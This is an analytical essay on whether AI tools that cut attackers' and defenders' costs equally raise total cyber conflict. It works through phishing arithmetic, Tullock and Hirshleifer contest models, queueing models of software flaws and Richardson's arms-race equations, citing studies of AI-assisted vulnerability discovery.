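# When AI Helps Attackers and Defenders Equally: Does Total Conflict Rise?

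## What it means for AI to help both sides equally

Artificial intelligence makes it easier both to attack people and organisations and to protect them. A language model that writes convincing scam emails can also sort scam emails from real ones, and a model that finds a mistake in a program helps both thieves and the people who maintain the program. Most research on the subject is about which side gains more. A separate question is what happens to the total amount of attack, defence and damage when both sides gain equally.

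In phishing, a sender poses as a bank or an employer to get people's passwords. Suppose a sender pays $1,000 a week to send a million messages. A mail company pays another $1,000 to check them with a filter, a program that blocks messages it rates as hostile. If the filter blocks all but 1,000, and one in a hundred of the people who see those gives up a password, the sender collects ten passwords a week.

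Now both jobs cost a tenth as much. If each side does exactly what it did before, their combined spending falls from $2,000 to $200 and nothing else changes. If each side keeps spending $1,000, the sender sends ten million messages and the filter checks them all. The filter still stops 99.9% of them, so each message is as likely to succeed as before, but 100 people a week lose a password.

### Equal costs, and other kinds of equality

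Symmetric adoption means that both sides get AI tools that lower the cost of their effort by about the same factor, which is ten in the phishing example. Effort here means units of attack or defence produced, such as messages sent or systems checked, not the money spent on them. Symmetric adoption does not require equal access to the tools, equal use of them or equal benefit from them.

AI developers can deliberately give defenders access to a model before attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from public release because it was skilled at finding ways to break into software. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, large technology, security and financial organisations got early access, along with the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. This was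 meant to let them fix weaknesses before comparable tools spread.

Attackers and defenders can differ in how much they use a tool, even when anyone can buy it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who invests something has an advantage over a company that invests nothing in its defence.

 

Benefit is the hardest of these to equalise. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, observe that if a tenth of an attacker's attempts fail because the model reported a weakness that did not exist, the attacker loses a tenth of the proceeds and can continue. A bank whose automated defences made mistakes at that rate would have to switch them off. Defenders also have advantages, since they decide which connections, permissions and programs exist on their networks. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense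 Balance*, collected nine such arguments for each side and concluded that no single answer covers them. According to a summary from CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Lohn works, defenders could gain more than attackers by imposing delays and frictions, but that advantage is far from guaranteed.

### Five quantities that can move separately

In the phishing example, the question "Did things get worse?" has at least five answers. The table adds that 100 of the original million messages go to a particular firm, and that the sender wins that week's contest if at least one of them reaches an employee. A contest is a game in which each side spends to raise its chance of winning a prize, and nobody gets back what they spend.

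| Quantity, per week | Before | Ten times cheaper, same output | Ten times cheaper, same budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of winning the contest over the firm | 9.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Volume (messages sent) | 1 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| Total spending | $2,000 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Harm (passwords lost) | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The jump from 9.5% to 63% comes from repetition alone. If each of N attempts succeeds with probability q, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, applies this formula to speed. If attack and defence accelerate by the same factor, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, but more attacks fit into the same period. Repetition helps the attacker much less when the attempts are not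 independent. Automated attacks have mostly repeated one trick, so against a given target they all fail or all succeed, and a thousand copies are hardly better than one. Lohn is concerned that AI could make each attempt different.

Volume is the number of hostile acts and defensive responses in a period, whether or not they succeed. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models it for software flaws, which are mistakes in a program that an attacker can use to make it do something it should not. In the model, a flaw stays open until the program's maintainers patch it (change the code to remove it) or an attacker exploits it. In one example, five new flaws appear per period and attackers exploit 2.06. When everything runs four times faster, the number of open flaws stays the same but exploits rise to 8.24 per period, still about 41%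 of new flaws.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that new flaws also arrive four times faster. If arrivals stayed at five a period, defenders could patch ten, twice what they need. In another run of the same model, with 100 new flaws a period and twice the needed capacity, attackers exploited only 0.29.

Total spending is the price of a unit of effort times the number of units. A tenfold fall in price therefore lowers spending if effort grows less than tenfold, and raises it if effort grows more.

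Harm is the hardest of the five to measure. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculate expected yearly damage from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They distinguish "efficacy uplift", a better chance of success, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks. The distinction is useful, but the model counts damage only from successful attacks, and people also spend time dealing with failed ones. False positives, which are harmless messages or events that a filter flags as hostile, also cause harm. A job applicant whose real email lands in a junk folder bears an external cost, meaning harm or expense that falls on people who are neither the attacker nor the defender.

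Harm can also fall while the odds of a break-in stay the same. In numerical experiments reported in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), faster repair shortened break-ins without making them less likely.

### The offence-defence balance

Scholars of war call the odds between two sides the offence-defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $100 million and an invader would need $300 million to break through, the balance is three. Higher numbers favour the defender. For email and software, where nobody takes territory, the balance is the attacker's chance of succeeding against the defence it faces, either per attempt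 or per contest.

The ratio alone does not determine how much conflict there is. If every weapon in the example becomes ten times cheaper, the invader needs $30 million against a defence that now costs $10 million, so the balance is still three. But if the territory is worth $50 million to the invader, an invasion that would have lost $250 million at the old prices now gains $20 million. If the defender instead uses its savings to field ten times as many weapons, the invader again needs $300 million and does not invade, but the defender is back to spending $100 million.

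In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton analyses the costs and benefits of Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and concludes that any measurement of the balance has to count what an operation is worth as well as what it costs each side. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, harms should become less likely and less severe when the balance shifts toward defence. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what happens when both sides improve and the balance stays the same.

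A shift towards offence can leave states better or worse off, depending on where the balance starts. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. As offence gains the advantage, their welfare first falls and then rises, with the lowest point somewhere in the middle. They do best when defence is far ahead, because attacking is difficult and a small arsenal is enough to deter it.

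### The case for more conflict, and the case for less

The argument that symmetric adoption raises total conflict has four premises:

1. AI cuts both sides' costs by a similar factor.
2. The balance therefore stays put.
3. Cheaper effort means more effort.
4. More effort does harm even when the balance is unchanged.

AI could plausibly cut attackers' and defenders' costs similarly where they do nearly the same work, such as searching code for flaws. This is less plausible where defenders must also test a repair, install it and keep a business running in the meantime.

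If AI changes both sides' costs equally, the balance between offence and defence may still shift. It stays the same in the common contest formula, where the odds depend on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, and finds that growth in investment favours offence when investment is low and defence when it is high. In these models, equal growth can therefore favour either side, depending on how much they were investing at the start.

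Making attacks cheaper leads attackers to put in more effort if it makes new targets profitable. Carlini and colleagues write the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the attack. Suppose an attacker can make $1 from each user of a program with 10,000 users. If the attack costs $50,000 to develop, it isn't worth building. If the cost falls to $5,000, the attack makes a $5,000 profit, and the program's obscurity no longer protects it.

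The harm premise is easy to accept for successful attacks and for time spent checking failed ones. It is doubtful as a general rule about effort, because the effort defenders put into finding and repairing flaws prevents harm.

The rival view is that cheaper defence stops attacks from being tried. It starts from the fact that most internet users come to no visible harm in a given year, although their defences have many weaknesses. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains this by the economics of mass attack. Knowing a dog's name may open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. When an attack's expected gain is below its cost, nobody tries it. This is called deterrence, and Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, finds a version of it for AI, in which an attacker facing a sufficiently effective defence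 does best to invest nothing in AI.

Symmetric adoption affects both sides of that calculation. An attempt pays when qG is greater than c, where q is the chance of success, G the gain from a success and c the cost of trying. Suppose a stolen password sells for $200 and one in 100 phishing messages that reach an inbox yields a password. Each delivered message is then worth $2 on average. If each message costs a tenth of a cent to send, the mail company can deter the sender by letting through fewer than one in 2,000. If sending becomes ten times cheaper, the threshold falls to one in 20,000. A filter that initially lets through one in 1,000 would then have to become more than twenty times tighter to deter the sender.

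That may be quite achievable. If defences come in independent layers and an attacker must beat all of them, each new layer multiplies the attacker's difficulty. Even with the weak layers in Lohn's 2026 paper, which each fail 43% of the time, adding four more would cut the leak to about a thirtieth of its previous level. But the layers have to fail independently, and each one costs money and may block some real mail. If the odds instead follow the ratio of the two sides' efforts, a filter that only matches the sender's growth never reaches the threshold.

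The rival view has a stronger version for software. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, after an earlier model had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla argues that attackers have benefited from flaws that automated tools missed but a skilled person could find with months of work. In its view, making every flaw easy to find removes that advantage, and since a browser's flaws are finite, its maintainers can hope to find them all. This contradicts the assumption by Yun and colleagues that new flaws arrive faster in step with everything else. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that AI-written code could make bugs more complex as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders,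 assuming they can make patches and get them to users quickly.

Deterrence also cannot stop every attacker. Some want secrets or disruption and do not need a profit. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) models security in future mobile networks. In its model, better defence means that fewer attackers can profit from the known routes, but those who remain become willing to spend more on finding a new one.

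The two views may each be right about different systems. A browser has one body of code, so a single fix protects everyone who installs it. A mailbox, however, has to accept messages from strangers, and blocking ten million of them today doesn't reduce how many can arrive tomorrow.

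## A contest in which effort gets cheaper for both sides

In the phishing example, we assumed that the sender and the mail company each kept spending $1,000 a week after their costs fell to a tenth. A standard economic model gives conditions under which two sides would choose to keep their spending the same.

Gordon Tullock, an economist, proposed the model in 1980 to study people who spend money to win a political favour. Economists now use it for lawsuits, election campaigns and wars, and Bono builds a model of AI in cyberattack on the same kind of formula. An attacker produces x units of effort and a defender produces y units. The attacker wins with probability

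x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The winner gets a prize worth V, such as control of some data, and each unit of effort costs the side that produces it c, whether that side wins or loses. The exponent m, called the decisiveness of the contest, sets how strongly a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning. An attacker who produces twice as much effort as the defender wins 67% of the time if m is 1 and 80% of the time if m is 2.

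### Why the savings go into more effort

The attacker's expected profit is V·x^m/(x^m + y^m) − cx. Another unit of effort is worth producing as long as it adds more than c to the attacker's expected winnings, so the attacker stops where the two are equal:

m·V·x^(m−1)·y^m / (x^m + y^m)² = c

The defender's condition is the same with x and y swapped. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own effort alone. Since the two sides face the same prize and the same cost, they produce the same effort in equilibrium. Setting y = x reduces the left-hand side to mV/(4x), which gives

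x = y = mV/(4c)

Each side therefore spends cx = mV/4 and wins half the time. As Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) explain in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, this solution holds for m up to 2. Above that, each side would lose money on average by spending this much, and would do better to spend nothing.

The unit cost c appears in the formula for effort but not in the formula for spending. With a prize of $100, m = 1 and a unit cost of $1, each side produces 25 units and spends $25. If the unit cost falls to 10 cents, each side produces 250 units and still spends $25. In both cases, the attacker has a 50% chance of winning, and each side's expected profit is $25 ($50 in expected winnings minus $25 in spending).

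At 25 units each, both sides have reason to add more, because one more unit still adds about $1 to expected winnings and now costs 10 cents. If both had stayed there, each would have spent only $2.50 and made $47.50 on average. If the attacker adjusts first, its best choice is 133 units, which would win 84% of the time. The defender's best reply is 232 units, and the attacker's best reply to that is 250. After these three moves they are almost at the new equilibrium, where neither is better off than before the price fell.

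*Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, explains the result by measuring each side's effort in dollars spent. A dollar buys either side 1/c units of effort, so 1/c cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. The contest is over the same prize and no longer depends on c, so both sides face the same choice about dollars as before.

Frankel and Kartik (2026) find a similar result in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, which studies people who do something difficult, such as getting a degree, to show that they are more able than others. When the action gets easier, people do more of it and still use up the same share of the benefit, which is half in the textbook case. The result requires the action to get easier by the same factor for everyone, as effort does under symmetric adoption.

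### When the two sides differ

Data is often worth more to its owner than to a thief. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the solution for unequal prizes when m = 1. Suppose a successful attack would gain the attacker $100 and cost the defender $300. The attacker spends $18.75, the defender spends $56.25, and the attacker wins a quarter of the time. If effort becomes ten times cheaper for both, each side produces ten times as much effort, but their spending and the attacker's chance of winning stay the same.

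This also holds when one side is more skilled than the other. Suppose one unit of defence is as effective as three units of attack, because defenders know their own network. In a contest over $100, each side then spends $18.75 and the attacker wins a quarter of the time, whatever a unit costs.

The result holds even when one side has a tight budget. Suppose the defender can afford only $16 in an otherwise equal contest over $100. The defender spends all $16, and the attacker spends $24 and wins 60% of the time. Both sides still spend those amounts after effort gets cheaper.

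The odds change when costs fall more for one side than for the other. If the attacker's unit cost falls tenfold and the defender's only fivefold, the attacker wins two thirds of the time in a contest over $100. Total spending also falls, from $50 to about $44, because a lopsided contest gives both sides less reason to spend. In this model, then, AI reduces total spending only if it helps one side more than the other.

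The tenfold rise in effort is less robust than the constant spending, because it assumes that the hundredth unit of effort costs no more than the first. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) note in *Economics of Conflict* that it may be more reasonable to assume that each further unit costs more. For example, a defender who has already checked the important systems has to move on to obscure ones that take longer to understand. If x units cost cx² in total, equilibrium effort with m = 1 is the square root of V/(8c). A tenfold fall in c then raises effort only 3.2 times, and each side still spends $12.50.

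AI may also reduce only part of the cost. Suppose half of the $1 unit cost pays for somebody's time, which AI does not save, and AI cuts the other half from 50 cents to 5. The unit cost falls to 55 cents, and each side's effort rises from 25 units to about 45. Much software repair probably fits this case.

### What raises spending

Each side spends mV/4, so doubling either the prize (V) or the decisiveness (m) doubles spending. With a prize of $100 and m = 2, each side spends $50, so their combined spending equals the prize. AI could increase the prize by, for instance, making stolen data more useful to thieves.

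AI's effect on decisiveness is harder to guess. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe the decisiveness parameter, m, as a measure of how little luck there is in the contest. The less luck there is, the more an extra dollar improves a side's chances. A small lead would matter a great deal if a filter could catch nearly everything written with weaker models and almost nothing written with stronger ones, but it would matter less if both sides' tools made frequent random mistakes. Decisiveness also affects whether an equal contest stays equal. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, Hirshleifer (2000) argues that success makes further success easier, so one side is likely to end up dominant unless decisiveness is fairly low.

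Spending does not rise with m forever. At m = 3, the formula no longer works, because it would have each side spend $75 in a contest over $100. Baye and colleagues prove that above m = 2 there is an equilibrium in which both sides choose their spending at random and their total, on average, never exceeds the prize. They compare this with an experiment by Millner and Pratt, in which people competed in pairs for $8. At m = 1, the predicted spending was $2 each, and people spent $2.24. At m = 3, the formula would give $6, but people spent $3.34. Higher decisiveness did raise spending, but the two players together still spent only 84% of the prize.

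Other experiments suggest that the basic formula predicts too little spending for small prizes. Dickson et al. report that people in Tullock experiments routinely spend more than the equilibrium amount. They attribute this to an extra dollar mattering less to people who have already won a lot, which leads to overspending when the stakes are small and underspending when they are large.

*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) analyses contests with many rounds, such as best-of-seven series. In these contests, a lucky early win can turn an even race into a lopsided one, which limits how much the two sides spend. The paper proves that their combined spending never reaches the value of the prize, even if the series could go on indefinitely.

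The third thing that raises spending on effort is entry. Suppose n equal contestants compete for one prize, with m = 1. Corchón shows that they spend V(n − 1)/n between them and that each has an expected profit of V/n². If joining the contest costs F, newcomers keep joining until that profit has fallen to F, so n is the square root of V/F. With a prize of $100:

| | Entry cost $4 | Entry cost $1 |
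|---|---|---|
| Contestants | 5 | 10 |
| Total spending on effort | $80 | $90 |
| Total spending on entry | $20 | $10 |
| Each contestant's chance of winning | 20% | 10% |

Total spending is $100 whether or not entry gets cheaper, because people keep joining until no profit is left. Cheaper entry shifts spending from joining to fighting. If effort also becomes ten times cheaper, falling from $1 to 10 cents a unit, total effort rises from 80 units to 900.

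New entrants can also shift the balance within each contest. Suppose one contestant owns the prize and the rest are thieves. With four thieves, the owner keeps the prize 20% of the time. With nine, the owner keeps it 10% of the time, although everyone still has the same tools at the same price.

In Corchón's version, the cost of entry is the income a contestant could have earned by doing something productive. For a would-be hacker, this cost might include months of learning to write malicious software, which AI could shorten. It also includes the risk of getting caught. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* counts that risk separately from the cost of developing an attack, and there is no obvious reason AI would reduce both by the same factor.

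In this model, cheaper effort does not by itself bring in new contestants. Suppose two experts can each produce a unit of effort for $1 and a novice needs $3. In Corchón's solution for unequal contestants, the third stays out if its unit cost is at least the sum of the other two's, so the novice stays out. This is still true if all three costs fall tenfold. But if AI brings all three down to 10 cents, the novice joins, and total spending in a contest over a $100 prize rises from $50 to $67. An AI that helps beginners catch up with experts could therefore increase spending even if attackers and defenders gain equally on average.

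### Costs that neither side pays

So far the only costs are the contestants' own. Suppose each unit of effort, by either side, also imposes a cost of h on outsiders. The total external cost is then h times the total effort, or hmV/(2c).

Suppose the prize is $100, m = 1, and outsiders lose h = 10 cents for each unit of effort. At a unit cost of $1, the two sides produce 50 units between them and outsiders lose $5. If the unit cost falls to 10 cents, they produce 500 units and outsiders lose $50, which equals the two sides' combined profit. Each side still spends $25, has a 50% chance of winning and expects a $25 profit, so neither has a financial reason to cut back. A regulator who looked only at security budgets and break-in rates would see no change.

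The assumption that h stays constant matters a lot here. If AI also lets outsiders deal with each message at a tenth of the cost, h falls to 1 cent and their loss stays at $5. When defensive effort benefits outsiders, as repairs to shared code do, h is negative and more volume is good. The model can't be used to determine whether harmful or beneficial effort predominates, and the economics of conflict has often set that question aside. For example, *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) lists collateral damage among the topics omitted for lack of space.

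### When an attack is worth trying

Both sides always fight in a Tullock contest. If the defender did nothing, the attacker could win the whole prize with a tiny effort, but a slightly larger effort by the defender would win most of it back. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considered this a crucial flaw of the formula because countries and people sometimes leave each other alone.

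Many attackers face the simpler choice of whether a single attempt is worth its cost. If success would bring $100, an attempt that costs $10 needs a 10% chance of success to break even, while one that costs $1 needs only a 1% chance.

Suppose there are 1,000 targets, and the attacker's chance of success against them is spread evenly between 0 and 20%. At $10 an attempt, attackers try the 500 targets above 10% and succeed about 75 times. At $1, they try 950 targets and succeed about 100 times. The success rate falls from 15% to 10.5%, even though no target's defences have changed. Someone who watched only that rate would think defenders were doing better.

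Under symmetric adoption, defenders can buy more protection too. Whether they can afford to restore deterrence depends on how much each added unit of defence lowers the attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attempt counts as one unit of attack in the Tullock formula with m = 1, so that it succeeds with probability 1/(1 + y) against y units of defence. Holding that probability to 10% takes 9 units, and holding it to 1% takes 99. If the price of a unit falls from $1 to 10 cents, the defender who paid $9 for the first level of protection can buy the second for $9.90. The defender can therefore deter the attacker for about the same budget as before, but only by spending everything it saved from the lower price on more defence.

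Now suppose that each unit of defence is an independent layer that halves the attacker's chance of success. Four layers at $1 each bring that chance below 10%, and seven at 10 cents each bring it below 1%. With defences like these, equal gains cut the cost of deterrence from $4 to 70 cents.

The order of moves also matters. In the Tullock contest both sides choose their effort at the same time, while in Majumdar and Chavan's model the defender commits to its spending before the attacker decides how hard to search for a weakness. A defender who commits first can deter an attacker even under the Tullock formula with m = 1. Once the defender's effort reaches V/c, where V is the attacker's prize, the attacker's first unit of effort costs more than it adds to expected winnings.

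That much effort costs the defender exactly V, whatever the value of c. If the defender has only as much at stake as the attacker, deterrence costs as much as the loss it prevents. In the earlier case, the attacker would gain $100 and the defender would lose $300, so spending $100 on deterrence leaves the defender with $200. Choosing at the same time as the attacker would leave it with about $169 on average. The defender therefore prefers to deter, and there are no attacks at either price of effort. When that price falls tenfold, the defender still goes from 100 units of effort to 1,000. If its checks sometimes block innocent people, it blocks more of them.

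### A small chance of disaster, many times over

Some attempts carry a small chance of something much worse than losing the prize. For instance, malicious software might spread further than its author intended and shut down a hospital. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%. In 10,000 attempts, it rises to about 63%.

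To keep the total risk at 10% over 10,000 attempts, the risk per attempt would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. The contest gives neither side an incentive to lower it, because harm to the hospital doesn't affect either side's profit. As with break-ins, repetition adds less to the total risk if the attempts are all copies of the same program.

Repetition also helps defenders. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, each round of testing has a chance of at least ε of finding any given weakness, so the probability that the weakness is still open after t rounds is at most (1 − ε)^t. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this upper limit is about 90% after 1,000 rounds and 37% after 10,000. Cheaper testing lets defenders run more rounds and so close weaknesses faster, provided that repairs work and later updates do not undo them.

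However, a defender who wants to be safe has to find every weakness, because an attacker needs only one. With 1,000 weaknesses and the same ε, Majumdar and Chavan's bound guarantees a 95% chance of finding all of them only after about 99,000 rounds. If new kinds of attack keep becoming possible, the defender may never finish, even though it eventually closes each particular weakness.

### Ratios or differences

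The constant odds and constant spending come from a formula in which only the ratio of the two efforts matters. Hirshleifer compared it with one in which the difference matters. The attacker then wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(k(y − x)))

where exp(z) is 2.718 to the power z, and k plays a role similar to m. With k = 0.04, an attacker who produces 30 units against 20 wins 60% of the time, about the same as under the ratio formula with m = 1. If both sides produce ten times as much, the ratio formula still gives 60%. The difference formula gives 98%, because the attacker is now 100 units ahead.

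Under the difference formula, peace is possible. Hirshleifer's example has a prize of $100, k = 0.04 and a unit cost of $1. If neither side makes any effort, each gets half the prize. A side's first unit of effort would cost $1 and raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth $1, so neither side has a reason to start.

At 10 cents a unit, both sides have a reason to start fighting. Ewerhart shows that a fall in both sides' costs works like an increase in the prize and can turn peace into war. No pair of fixed efforts then satisfies both sides, since each would rather be slightly ahead or give up and save the money. Ewerhart and Sun (2018), in *Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest*, prove that two equal sides have exactly one equilibrium, in which they choose from a finite set of spending levels that includes zero. Since zero is one of the choices, each side's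 average profit equals what it would get by doing nothing against an opponent who sometimes fights. That is less than the $50 each had in peace, so cheaper effort has left both sides worse off.

| Prize of $100 for each side | Ratio formula (m = 1) | Difference formula (k = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with 30 units against 20 | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of winning with 300 units against 200 | 60% | 98% |
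| Each side's effort at $1 a unit | 25 | 0 |
| Each side's effort at 10 cents a unit | 250 | Random, sometimes 0 |
| Each side's profit at $1 a unit | $25 | $50 |
| Each side's profit at 10 cents a unit | $25 | Less than $50 |

Cheaper effort can also lead a side that had given up to fight. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth $400 to one side and $100 to the other, and effort costs $1 a unit. The first side produces about 66 units and the second produces none, because catching up would cost more than it is worth. Even so, the second side gets the prize 7% of the time. At 10 cents a unit, the first side would produce about 127 units against an opponent who did nothing. But the second side would no longer give up, because it could answer with 217 units for about $22 and win 97% of the time.

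The result that equal gains leave spending and the odds unchanged therefore depends on the ratio formula, as do the numbers in the entry example. Under both formulas, two equal sides produce at least as much effort as before when effort gets cheaper, so the concern about external costs applies under either one. The 10% and 1% thresholds and the disaster calculation use neither formula.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to fit battles on open ground with full information, and the difference formula to fit conflicts with hiding places, poor information and tired victors. Computer networks seem closer to the second description, since intruders often don't know what a network contains or where to find it. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun consider either formula plausible, depending on the application. The ratio formula fits if luck multiplies each side's effort, and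 the difference formula fits if luck adds to or subtracts from it.

Economists mostly use the ratio formula. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe four kinds of theoretical derivation for contest formulas and find that the ratio formula has all four. Corchón objects to the difference formula because its odds depend on the unit of measurement, so counting in cents gives a different answer from counting in dollars. This objection is fair if k stays the same when the unit changes, but it is weaker for messages or scans, which come in natural units.

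The ratio formula is popular partly because it is convenient. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that economists have used the difference formula less because many models built on it have no equilibrium in fixed efforts. They also wrote in 2007 that they knew of no empirical estimates of such formulas for conflict, unlike the formulas economists use for production.

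## Arms races between states and between traders

In the contest formulas, each side chooses its effort once, but rival countries watch each other and adjust over years. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described that process with a pair of equations. In his model, two countries' arms can stay exactly equal while growing without limit.

### Richardson's equations

Let x and y stand for the arms of two countries. They change over time at the rates

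dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) gives the example of Britain, whose policy before the First World War was to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. The fatigue coefficients, a and b, measure how much a country's existing arms slow further growth, for instance because they are expensive. Grievance, measured by g and h, is a constant pressure that would make a country arm even if its neighbour were unarmed.

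The race comes to rest when both rates are zero. The first country is then content with x = (ky + g)/a, so each extra unit on the other side raises its resting level by k/a. The second country answers each extra unit with l/b of its own. After a full round, one additional unit has therefore produced kl/(ab) more. If that is less than one, each round adds less than the round before and the race settles. The condition for stability is

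ab > kl

The same condition comes out of the equations directly. Let u and v be the two countries' distances from the resting point. The grievances cancel, leaving du/dt = kv − au and dv/dt = lu − bv. These have solutions that grow or shrink as exp(λt), where

λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

Both values of λ are real. They add up to −(a + b), which is negative, and their product is ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, both values are negative and any disturbance dies away. If ab is smaller, one of them is positive and the disturbance grows exponentially.

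Suppose two equal countries measure their arms in billions of dollars, and each has a fatigue of 1, a grievance of 10 and a reaction of 0.5. Then kl (0.25) is less than ab (1), so the race is stable. Each country's arms settle at $20 billion, where reaction and grievance each add $10 billion a year and fatigue removes $20 billion. If both start with no arms, each has about $8 billion after one year and $18 billion after five.

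If both reactions rise to 1.2, kl is 1.44. Each country then has 86 after five years, 319 after ten and 2,680 after twenty. Richardson suggested that growth like this could lead to war, though Smith points out that it could also lead to bankruptcy.

The arms pile up well before the race becomes unstable:

| Each side's reaction (k = l) | kl | Arms on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Settle at 20 |
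| 0.8 | 0.64 | Settle at 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | Settle at 100 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | Settle at 200 |
| 1 | 1 | Grow by 10 every year |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | Grow exponentially |

Neither country is ahead in any row, but nearly doubling both reactions, from 0.5 to 0.95, leaves each with ten times as many arms. By contrast, if only one country doubled its reaction from 0.5 to 1, kl would be 0.5 and the race would still settle.

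Instability can also lead to disarmament. If the countries feel goodwill towards each other, grievance is negative. With reactions of 1.2 and a grievance of −10, two countries that start with 40 each disarm completely in about eight years, because each cut encourages the other side to cut. If they start with 60 each, they have about 100 each by then.

Adding a rival can also set off a race. Two countries with reactions of 0.6 settle at 25 each. If an identical third country joins, each reacts to two others, for a total of 1.2, and all three arm without limit. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair would be stable alone.

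### Delays, prices and the missing choice

Countries also take time to respond. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) assumes that every response comes after the same delay, including a country's response to its own arms. The paper proves that even a race with ab > kl becomes unstable if the delay is too long. In the example that settled at 20, the limit is about one year. With a longer delay, a small lead for one country turns into a larger lead for the other, and the swings keep growing.

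If both countries reacted four times as strongly to their own arms and to each other's, the limit would fall to about three months. So faster decisions steady the race only if information also arrives faster. Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond a certain reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it. That goes further than their mathematics, which describes the level of arms but not the decision to go to war.

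The equations contain no prices either, so the effect of cheaper weapons depends on what x and y count. If they count weapons, and fatigue comes from paying for them, cheaper weapons lower a and b. Halving both in the stable example makes the arms grow forever. If x and y count dollars, and each country reacts to the other's budget, a fall in price need not change anything, just as spending stayed the same under the ratio formula. Smith considers this looseness both a strength and a weakness, because the model fits warships, budgets or feelings of hostility, but it is hard to say what evidence would refute it.

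The standard objection to the model is that nobody in it chooses anything. Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Countries in the model have no goals, so it can't show whether a country would be better off if it stopped arming. Later researchers tried to fix this. According to Smith, Intriligator derived equations of the same type from the best strategies in a nuclear war, and economists often add national income as a limit on spending.

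Brito and Intriligator pointed out that Richardson's linear model doesn't fit weapons for which doubling the spending more than doubles the result. An arms race in such weapons may settle at any of several levels, and an agreement could move both countries from a high level to a low one. Software may be such a weapon, since it costs a lot to write and little to copy.

Evidence for the equations is weak. Richardson found that the military spending of the two European alliances grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, as the model predicts for an unstable race. But the same growth would occur if arms industries expanded for domestic reasons, or if two countries were both reacting to a third. Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. The equations fitted India and Pakistan better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down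 around the time both became nuclear powers. I would not use these equations to forecast, but they do explain how a race between evenly matched sides can become very expensive.

### Choosing whether to attack

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two equal states and adds the choice that Richardson left out, between peace and war. While the states are at peace, they split whatever they disagree about and keep paying for arms. If they fight, the loser ceases to exist, and the winner takes everything and can stop arming.

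Suppose each state has an income of 100 a year and spends 10 of it on arms. They also share river revenue of 20 a year. A victor would get all of that revenue and another 50 a year from conquered land, but would pay 20 a year for war damage. If each state values next year's income at 90% of this year's, attacking pays only when the chance of winning is above 67%. If each spends 30 on arms instead, a 54% chance is enough, because the extra spending makes peace less valuable and a victor no longer has to pay for arms.

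The damage a war would do affects the decision to attack separately from the odds of winning. In the example with arms spending of 10, an attack would not be worthwhile even with certain victory if the war cost the winner more than 64 a year. A more destructive weapon can therefore prevent war without improving the defender's chance of winning. The paper interprets nuclear weapons this way when each side could still fire them after being attacked.

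As the advantage shifts towards offence, each state needs more arms to deter the other from attacking, so both become poorer even while they are at peace. Eventually peace breaks down. After that, a further shift towards offence makes the states better off.

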